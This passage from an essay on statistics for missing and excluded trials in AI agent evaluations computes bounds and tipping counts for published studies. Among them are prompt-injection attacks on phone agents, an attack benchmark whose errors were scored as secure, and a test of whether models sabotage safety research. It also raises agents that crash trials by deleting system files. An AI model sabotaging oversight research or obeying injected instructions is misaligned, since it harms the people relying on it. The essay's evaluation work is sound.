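If an evaluation runs each task several times, the scored attempts at a task are evidence of how its missing attempts would have gone. Suppose again that the running example has five attempts at each of 100 tasks, with the 9 fails spread over 6 tasks. Of the 40 excluded attempts, 37 are at tasks with no recorded fail. The other 3 are at two of the six tasks with fails. One of these tasks has 1 fail in 3 scored attempts and 2 attempts missing, and the other has 2 fails in 4 scored attempts and 1 missing.

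Applying each task's own failure rate to its missing attempts gives 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/2, or about 1.2 expected fails, compared with 0.8 using the overall failure rate. But 1.2 is probably too low, because three or four passes in a row don't show that a task never fails. A very cautious evaluator could add one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to every task's record. A task with four passes out of four then has a failure rate of 1/6, and the prediction for all 40 missing attempts rises to about 8 fails. That is less than half of the 17 needed to overturn the 95% claim, but well above the 2 needed to overturn the 98% claim.

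The differences between tasks also show how large a tipping odds ratio is plausible. The six tasks with fails had 27 scored attempts, of which 9 (33%) failed. If all 40 excluded attempts had been at tasks as hard as these, about 13 would have failed. That is an odds ratio of 25, below the 33 at which the 95% claim fails. The 33% failure rate is also likely to be an overestimate, since we picked the six tasks because they had fails. So differences in difficulty between tasks probably can't overturn the 95% claim on their own, but they could easily overturn the 98% claim, which has a tipping odds ratio of 1.28.

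Tasks in other benchmarks differ much more in difficulty. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench, the pooled pass rates across agents ranged from 1.7% to 95% on those tasks. The odds of failing the hardest task were more than a thousand times the odds of failing the easiest. If exclusions in such a benchmark fall mainly on hard tasks, an odds ratio of 33 is not unusual.

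This method needs some scored attempts at each task. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), the tests for the same five Terminal-Bench tasks timed out at every effort setting and with both agent programs. The evaluators kept these trials in the denominator, but nobody could have predicted their outcomes from other attempts. The method also assumes that, among attempts at the same task, exclusion is unrelated to the outcome. If an agent sometimes crashes a trial by deleting system files, the scored attempts will include only those in which it left the files alone.

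### Following up a random sample

Survey statisticians found a way to avoid that assumption in the 1940s. *Estimation of Mean in Presence of Non Response Using Exponential Estimator* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2009) describes the method of Hansen and Hurwitz (1946). Researchers mail a questionnaire to everyone in a sample, list those who haven't replied by the deadline, draw some of them at random, and make a special effort to get their answers. *Two-phase sampling in estimation of population mean in the presence of non-response* (Chaudhary, Prajapati and Singh, 2014) adds that this second step uses personal interviews, which cost more than letters but reach people who ignore letters.

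For a pass rate, the evaluator draws some of the m excluded trials at random and establishes how each would have gone. If the share that pass is q̂, the estimate is

$$\text{estimated full pass rate} = \frac{s + m\hat q}{N}$$

This is the bias identity with a measured value in place of the unknown q. The estimate is unbiased regardless of why the trials went missing, because the evaluator chose the sample at random.

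Suppose the evaluator follows up 20 of the 40 excluded trials and finds that 2 of them fail. Then q̂ is 90%, and the estimated full pass rate is 487/500, or 97.4%. Checking only half of the excluded trials adds a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is small because the excluded trials make up only 8% of the total.

If none of the 20 failed, there could still be fails among the other 20. With 5 fails among the 40, a random half would miss all of them only 2.4% of the time. With 4, it would miss them 5.3% of the time. The 95% upper limit is therefore 4 fails among the 40. The same calculation works if some of the 20 failed:

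| Fails among the 20 followed up | 95% upper limit on fails among all 40 | Lowest full pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 97.4% |
| 1 | 6 | 97.0% |
| 2 | 9 | 96.4% |
| 3 | 11 | 96.0% |
| 4 | 13 | 95.6% |
| 5 | 16 | 95.0% |

It would take 17 fails to overturn the 95% claim, so it would still hold even with 5 fails in the follow-up. Checking six trials would have been enough to test this claim alone, provided all six passed.

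The 98% claim is much harder to confirm because 2 fails overturn it. If exactly 2 of the 40 would have failed, a sample of 20 would miss both 24% of the time. To rule out 2 fails with 95% confidence, the evaluator would have to check 31 of the 40 and find that every one passed, so it makes sense to check all 40.

The evaluator may be unable to determine how some of the sampled trials would have gone. Swapping them for easier ones would make the sample no longer random, so the safe choice is to count them as fails. If 17 of the 20 pass and 3 remain unresolved, the upper limit on fails is 11, and the 95% claim still holds.

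An evaluator who knows why the trials were excluded can choose which ones are most worth checking. If a power cut caused 25 of the exclusions and the agents' actions caused the other 15, it would be sensible to check all 15 and only a few of the 25.

### Rerunning until a trial completes

Rerunning the task is the obvious way to establish an outcome for many of the sampled trials, but a rerun is a new draw and may not match the lost outcome. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.

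This doesn't matter much for estimating how often the system passes, though it loosens the upper limit slightly. If 20 reruns all pass, the 95% upper limit on the average failure rate for the 40 excluded tasks is 13.9%, or about 5.6 expected fails. But an evaluator can find out whether the agent deleted something on a particular occasion only from the log of that occasion.

A more serious problem arises if the evaluator reruns each excluded task until it completes. In the first section's example, 8 of the 40 excluded trials would have failed, so the harness loses 47% of failing trials but only 6.6% of passing ones. Suppose the tasks are all alike and the harness loses reruns at the same rates. Completed reruns will then pass 98.04% of the time, the same rate as the original scored trials, so the 40 tasks will end up with about 39 passes and 1 fail. The reported rate stays at 98.04%, although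 the true figure is 96.6%. The bias is the same as if the evaluator had dropped the 40 trials, but the report now shows all 500 trials as scored.

Reruns restore hard tasks that crash more often to their proper weight, but they can't remove the bias from a link between crashing and failing *within* a task. UK AISI warns of a related effect in Inspect's documentation. If a bug in an agent affects only certain inputs, those inputs get more attempts and so possibly more chances to succeed. UK AISI recommends checking whether retried samples have significantly different results from the others.

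Some trials will never complete. UK AISI describes agent evaluations in which a few samples hang, someone kills the process, and the retry hangs on the same samples. A rerun can also stop early for a new reason. In *AOS-Bench*, two reruns of Claude Opus 5 stopped because the model refused to continue.

It is safer to rerun each sampled trial a fixed number of times and count another crash as unresolved. It is better still to remove the cause of the crash first, but Anthropic's experiment suggests a limit to this. Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended level prevented crashes without significantly changing scores. Beyond that, the success rate rose faster than the error rate fell, because the extra resources made the test easier by letting agents use methods that had previously been impossible.

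### Rules, blind review and retry logs

An evaluator who decides which trials to rerun after seeing the results can rerun mostly the bad ones, even without meaning to. Fixing the rules in advance prevents this. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu and colleagues replace a run only if an infrastructure or API failure stopped it without a valid result, and they choose the replacement run beforehand. Timeouts and out-of-memory errors count as the agent's failures. *Scientist World* (2026), on AI agents that reproduce research, restarts a trial if it fails before producing any score. If it fails later, the evaluators set it aside for review, so nobody can quietly retry a run that already scored badly.

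The rules should also state how many excluded trials the evaluator will check, how many times each will be rerun, and how unresolved trials will be handled. An evaluator who can stop checking at any time will be tempted to stop after a run of passes.

Logs can be ambiguous, and a reviewer who knows that the reported rate is 98.04% and that a second fail would bring it below 98% may leniently count an unclear log as a pass. Reviewers should therefore not know the reported rate, the threshold or, where possible, which model produced the log. Kirgis and colleagues partly did this by withholding the recorded result from the language models that judged whether a submission was correct.

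Blinding can remove information that reviewers need. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), three language models reviewed 150 failed runs and classified each failure without seeing which model had produced the run, the outcome or the original label. For two of the seven types of failure, the blinded records lacked the information that defined the type, and the reviewers never chose either. On the other five types, the original label matched the reviewers' majority choice 77% of the time. That is good enough to compare overall patterns, as the paper does, but a claimed 98% pass rate that depends on two trials needs more reliable verdicts. An evaluator can estimate the reviewers' error rate by taking scored trials with known verdicts, cutting their logs short so that they look like crashed trials, and mixing them in with the excluded ones.

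Finally, the evaluator should keep a record of every attempt, including those that a retry replaced. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a test of small coding agents, accounts for all 4,644 jobs its evaluators started. They reran each of the 24 jobs that stopped early once, and analysed the remaining 4,620, which include the reruns. Eight of the 24 had left no row in the results file, and the evaluators could count them only because they had a separate list of every job they started.

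Even a complete list of excluded trials doesn't always show why they failed. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists 105 attempts besides the 2,025 used for its scores. It attributes 49 of them to the provider's infrastructure and 11 to failed validation checks. The other 45 each ended with an unanswered request to the model and no recorded reason, so the evaluators left their cause unresolved.

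## What do the indices show when applied to published evaluations?

Three evaluations from 2026 report enough counts to calculate worst-case bounds, tipping counts and tipping odds ratios. *MobileWorldSafety* tests whether AI agents that operate a phone follow malicious instructions hidden in messages, web pages and files. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* re-examines ASB, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. *JudgeSense* tests whether a judge model gives the same verdict under two wordings of the same instructions.

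The last three columns of the table, and the 370 and 243 in the bottom row, are calculated from the published counts. A pass means that the agent resisted the attack or, for the judge, that it gave the same verdict under both wordings.

| Case | Attempted | Scored | Excluded | Passed | Threshold | Worst-case bounds | Tipping count | Tipping odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142 | 120 | 22 | 63 | 45%; 50% | 44.4–59.9% | 22; 15 | 26; 1.9 |
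| Phone agent, MAI-UI-8B | 142 | 89 | 53 | 53 | 45%; 50% | 37.3–74.6% | 43; 36 | 5.7; 2.9 |
| Phone agent, Qwen3.5 with a warning | 142 | 127 | 15 | 80 | 54.9% | 56.3–66.9% | None | None |
| ASB run with every request rejected | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 95% | 0–100% | 21 | Undefined |
| Judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 500 | 370 | 130 | 243 | 80% | 48.6–74.6% | Already below | Already below |

The 80% threshold comes from *JudgeSense*. The 54.9% threshold is the highest pass rate Qwen3.5 could have had without the warning. The other thresholds are illustrative, because neither source sets an acceptable pass rate.

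### Phone agents that never reached the attack

*MobileWorldSafety* has 142 tasks in real Android apps. A program checks the final state of the phone, for example whether the agent sent an email to the attacker's address, and a language model classifies the ambiguous runs. A run fails if the agent carries out the attack fully or partly. The evaluators exclude a run if the agent never reaches the malicious content, so that a run doesn't count as safe only because the agent was incompetent.

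Two of the six models compared, MAI-UI-8B and GUI-Owl, specialise in operating screens. The attack succeeded in 40.4% and 44.3% of their scored runs, against 47.5–66.9% for the four general models. But the evaluators excluded 53 runs for MAI-UI-8B and 36 for GUI-Owl, compared with 12 to 24 for each general model. The paper concludes that the specialised models' lower rates largely reflect weak execution rather than robustness.

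The counts alone don't show that the ranking is wrong. The rates already leave out runs that never reached the attack, so MAI-UI-8B looks too safe only if attacks would have succeeded more often on its excluded runs than on its scored ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least vulnerable general model, attacks succeeded on 57 of 120 scored runs. If they had succeeded at the same rate on its 22 excluded runs, MAI-UI-8B would have the higher overall rate only if attacks had succeeded on at least 32 of its 53 excluded runs. That is 60%, compared with 40% of its scored runs, and the odds ratio at the tipping point is only about 2.1. A difference of that size could easily arise if, say, tasks with more steps are both harder to get through and more exposed to attack, so the ranking is uncertain.

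Without the assumption about Claude, the tipping count could range from 22 of the 53 (if Claude would have resisted on all its excluded runs) to 44 (if it would have given in on all of them). Every model attempted the same 142 tasks, so the evaluators could narrow this range by checking how often Claude gave in on the 53 tasks that defeated MAI-UI-8B. Knowing where the malicious instructions were in those tasks would also help, because all six models gave in least often to instructions hidden in a tool's response.

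If the question is only how often an agent does what an attacker wants, a run that never reaches the attack counts as a pass, and no data are missing. MAI-UI-8B did what the attacker wanted on 36 of 142 tasks (25.4%) and Claude did on 57 (40.1%). Counting this way widens the gap between them from 7 percentage points to 15.

### A defence that survives the worst case

The same evaluators also tried adding a warning to the system prompt that told the model not to trust content in its environment. The share of scored runs in which the model gave in fell from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5, and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini-3-Flash. The number of excluded runs hardly changed. Adding the excluded runs back gives these calculated ranges:

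| Model | Gave in without the warning (of 142) | Gave in with the warning (of 142) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 64–82 | 47–62 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73–89 | 51–70 |

The ranges don't overlap for either model. On these tasks the warning reduced successful attacks no matter how the excluded runs would have gone.

In the worst case, though, the difference is only two runs for Qwen3.5 and three for Gemini-3-Flash. The language model that classified ambiguous runs agreed with people in 92.1% of the 76 cases the evaluators checked, so a few labelling errors could erase the difference. A difference of two or three runs in 142 is also well within sampling error. The worst case can therefore overturn the claim that the warning would help on new tasks, but not the claim that it helped on these 142.

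*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well language models predict real people's answers, shows how much sampling error can add to the uncertainty from missing answers. In 270 comparisons between experimental conditions, it let the error on each missing answer take any value from 0 to 1. The resulting bounds excluded zero in 256 comparisons, but in only 102 once they also allowed for sampling error.

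Knowing the largest possible share of missing trials is sometimes enough to settle a comparison. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models act on what they know about their own weaknesses. In subjects where they were weak, models went ahead without help and got the answer wrong 60.0% of the time. This fell to 14.3% when an outside system decided whether they could proceed. The harness failed to parse 5.9% of responses overall (range 0 to 16%). If no more than 16% of trials were missing from either rate, the first can't be below 50.4% or the second above 28.0% (calculated from Wang's rates), so missing answers can't explain the improvement.

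### Errors that count as passes

ASB records every attack as either a success or a failure, and it records a failure even if a software error stops the request from reaching the model. ASB begins each conversation with two system messages, a format that the software running Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B rejects. In four runs described in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, that software rejected all 400 requests and ASB reported an attack success rate of 0%.

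No model received a request in any of those 400 trials, so the calculated bounds on the safety pass rate are 0% to 100%. The results still listed every trial as scored, with no exclusions and a perfect safety record. The evaluators had mistakenly left out their usual fix when they launched these runs, and they reran them with it.

A partial failure is harder to notice than a total one like this. One defence seemed to make no difference to Mistral-Nemo-12B until the evaluators stopped counting errors as secure. On the 320 cases that reached the model in all four runs, the defence raised the attack success rate from 30.3% to 35.6%. None of the indices can detect this problem from published counts, because they depend on the harness having a third verdict for trials that produced no result.

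### A judge that declined a quarter of its calls

*JudgeSense* tests 25 judge models on 880 items across four grading tasks. Each judge receives each item four times, twice in each of two wordings. Comparing the repeats shows how often a judge disagrees with itself on an identical prompt. The main result is the additional drop in agreement when the wording changes.

In the relevance task, the judge picks which of two passages better answers a query about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of these calls, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Sonnet's 1,000 calls under the two wordings produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 unreadable responses. The evaluators treat a pair with a refusal as unknown, but they count a pair with an unreadable response as a disagreement because the judge completed an answer.

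That leaves 130 of the 500 pairs unknown, and the published worst-case bounds on Sonnet's agreement rate are 48.6% and 74.6%. *JudgeSense* uses a threshold of 80%, below which rewording flips more than one verdict in five. Sonnet would be below that threshold even if every unknown pair had agreed. It would also rank last on this task, because each of the other 24 judges had an agreement rate of at least 83.8%.

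The published figures are inconsistent. The bounds imply that 243 of the other 370 pairs agreed (65.7%), but the main results list an agreement rate of 58.4%, which fits 216 of 370. If 216 pairs agreed, the bounds would be 43.2% and 69.2%. The width would be the same, and the upper bound would still be below 80%.

Both conclusions depend much more on how the evaluators treat unreadable responses. The 583 verdicts can form at most 291 complete pairs, so at least 209 of the 500 pairs would be unknown if unreadable responses also counted as missing. The upper bound would then rise to at least 85% with either set of figures. The evaluators don't treat this result as evidence about wording. Sonnet's responses were unreadable 32.7% of the time under one wording and 12.2% under the other, so much of the disagreement may be due to format.

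If the 130 unknown pairs contain all 249 refusals, Sonnet refused both wordings in 119 pairs and only one wording in the other 11. This suggests that its refusals depended mostly on the content of the item, so asking again in different words would probably recover few verdicts.

To compare the three Claude judges on the same items, the evaluators also recalculated the results using only the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. The results changed by less than one percentage point. The evaluators still consider the bounds necessary because a change of wording can affect whether a judge answers at all, so the experiment itself partly determines which items are answered.

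### Gaps disclosed without a total

A report can disclose missing results and still not give enough information for these calculations. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse requests for political manipulation, then tested many versions of it on broader safety benchmarks. Their audit found 112 files of refusal scores missing for WildJailbreak and 109 each for HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

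For each benchmark, the paper lists equal numbers of prompts and scored prompts (2,000, 602 and 313), so a version with all three files has no missing results to bound. If one file is missing, the version's average refusal rate has a possible range of 33 percentage points. For example, if the refusal rate is 90% on each of the other two benchmarks, the average could be from 60% to 93%. The code would report 90%, because it averages only the scores that are present.

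But the paper doesn't give the number of files that should exist. If there should be 150 WildJailbreak files, three-quarters are missing; if there should be 1,500, about 7% are. Without that total, readers can't calculate bounds or a tipping count for any claim about the versions as a group. López-Ávila and colleagues sensibly show results based on the refusal average only where all the required scores exist, and use a different judge's scores for their main comparisons. The files seem to be missing because scoring was unfinished. If so, finishing the scoring on the saved responses would fill the gap.

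Cases where the judge's output doesn't contain the expected phrase are also uncounted, because the code records them as "not a refusal" without logging the problem. If anything, this makes the refusal rate too low. For harmful prompts, that understates the model's safety, so the 84.75% refusal rate on 6,000 political prompts is a minimum as far as this error is concerned. For the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, where the model shouldn't refuse, the same error makes the model look better.

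One change to the training data lowered refusals on XSTest from 38 of 250 responses (15.2%) to 13 (5.2%). The tipping count is 25, because the code would have had to miss 25 refusals after the change and none before it to explain the whole improvement. López-Ávila and colleagues did log unreadable verdicts while preparing their training data, and found one among 40,293. Missing 25 of 250 is therefore very unlikely, unless the trained model's responses are much harder for the judge to classify.

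### A report with no exclusion count

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company, and found no instances of sabotage. It charts refusal rates but doesn't state how many trials were run or excluded, so the undisclosed-exclusion count can only be calculated per 100 scored trials. If all 100 were free of sabotage, adding back two dropped trials with sabotage would bring the pass rate below 99%, adding back six would bring it below 95%, and adding back 12 would bring it below 90%.

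These numbers only indicate to the evaluators how few exclusions would be worth mentioning. They don't show that Souly and colleagues dropped any trials, let alone trials with sabotage. They also can't show that the result is robust, because nobody outside the evaluation team can compare them with the number of trials dropped, if any.

The report itself gives two better reasons for caution. First, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the research tasks. These trials count as free of sabotage, but they provide little evidence about how the models behave on tasks they accept. Second, in trials without a user, some models that had stopped without attempting the task began to comply after a few automatic reminders, so a refused trial can still become informative.

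The other reason is that a language model flagged some transcripts as sabotage, and people reviewed only some of these, all of which were false alarms. Each flagged transcript that nobody reviewed is in effect a trial without a reliable verdict. If the report gave the numbers flagged and reviewed, and the reviewers had chosen transcripts at random, a reader could calculate an upper limit on real sabotage among the unreviewed ones, as in the previous section.

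The model that ran the simulation could rewind a conversation and try again, often after a refusal. These retries couldn't hide an earlier fail, because the flagged rate counts a trial if *any* version of the conversation looked like sabotage.

### Earlier uses of these indices

A literature search found no AI evaluation that uses ISNI, MinNI or a tipping-point analysis, but the search was too narrow to rule one out. Several recent evaluations come close, including the ones above that publish worst-case bounds.

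Other evaluations test one alternative assumption about refusals. *GYROval* (2026), which measures the cultural values that language models express, excludes refusals and then checks the result by replacing each refusal with the most common answer to the same item. This can only reinforce the most common answer, so it can't show how many refusals would need a different answer to change the result.

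*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three of Rubin's kinds of missingness to test how well statistical models of test results handle them. It lists safety refusals, along with slow connections and rate limits, as causes of data missing completely at random. Real refusals are rarely completely random. In *HealMed*, for example, 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in Swahili or Zulu.

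### The minimum disclosure

Some calculations in this section were impossible because the published evaluations left out a few numbers. Evaluators can make all the calculations possible by publishing the following.

| What to disclose | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Trials attempted, scored and passed | Worst-case bounds, tipping count and tipping odds ratio |
| Exclusions by cause | Deciding which trials are missing data, and how often they might have failed |
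| Exclusions by task and by system | Adjusting for difficulty, and comparing systems |
| Retries, and the results they replaced | Checking whether reruns hid any fails |
| The rule for each kind of missing verdict | Telling dropped trials from filled-in ones |

Readers need to know why trials are missing to judge whether a tipping odds ratio is plausible. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025), on clinical trials, advises against interpreting the size of a tipping point in isolation and recommends first comparing the patients who left with those who stayed. *Big Enough to Break Out* separates out the refusals that occurred before its evaluators had the provider's approval for high-risk cybersecurity work, so readers can tell that those refusals came from an access restriction and aren't evidence of the agent's ability.

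A breakdown by task matters most when several answers must all be correct. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of how models reason about preferences, a token limit cut off 185 of 8,640 responses, or 2.1%. The evaluators also score tasks in groups of six, and 144 groups had at least one missing answer. If each response belongs to one group, that is 10% of the groups. The evaluators published both counts and an upper bound that treats missing answers as correct but still counts known errors.

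*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) includes a simple check on retries. It rescored all 1,273 questions, counting every first-attempt failure as wrong even if a retry had succeeded. *InfraBench* is a good example of how to set rules for failures. It has a rule for each kind of failure and separately reports, as "uncovered", any attempt that left the environment too damaged to score.

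Medical researchers have a standard format for much of this. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials include a flow diagram, from recruitment to analysis, that shows how many patients in each treatment group started, how many dropped out and why, and how many the researchers analysed. CONSORT dates from 1996, but about a decade later 13% of the trials in the LOST-IT review still didn't report whether they had lost any patients.

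The drops manifest that Masters and colleagues propose does a similar job for software. It belongs to a "rollout card", a published package containing the record of every run and the rules that turned those records into scores. Each rule has a manifest listing the rows and fields it read, the filters it applied and the information it discarded. A run that crashes or otherwise fails stays in the record with a changed status. If privacy or licensing prevents the release of some data, the card lists what is missing and why.

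A flow diagram is easy to read, but nobody can rescore a trial from it. A rollout card lets another researcher apply a different rule to the same runs, and separate manifests are useful when two scores exclude different trials. But a manifest doesn't help someone who reads only the report, so evaluators should put the flow diagram's counts next to the headline rate and publish the manifest with the data.

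For the running example, suppose again that a power cut caused 25 of the 40 exclusions and the agent's own actions caused the other 15. One sentence can then contain most of the minimum disclosure:

> We attempted 500 trials once each and scored 460, of which 451 passed (98.0%). Under rules fixed in advance, we excluded 25 trials lost to a power cut and 15 that the agent's own actions ended. The pass rate across all 500 trials is therefore between 90.2% and 98.2%. It is below 95% only if at least 17 of the 40 excluded trials would have failed (tipping odds ratio 33).

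A breakdown by task can go in an appendix. Without it, a reader can still work out that even if all 15 trials the agent ended were fails, at least two of the 25 trials lost to the power cut would also have to be fails to overturn the 95% claim. If those 25 trials failed at the same rate as the scored trials, the chance of at least two fails would be about 9%.
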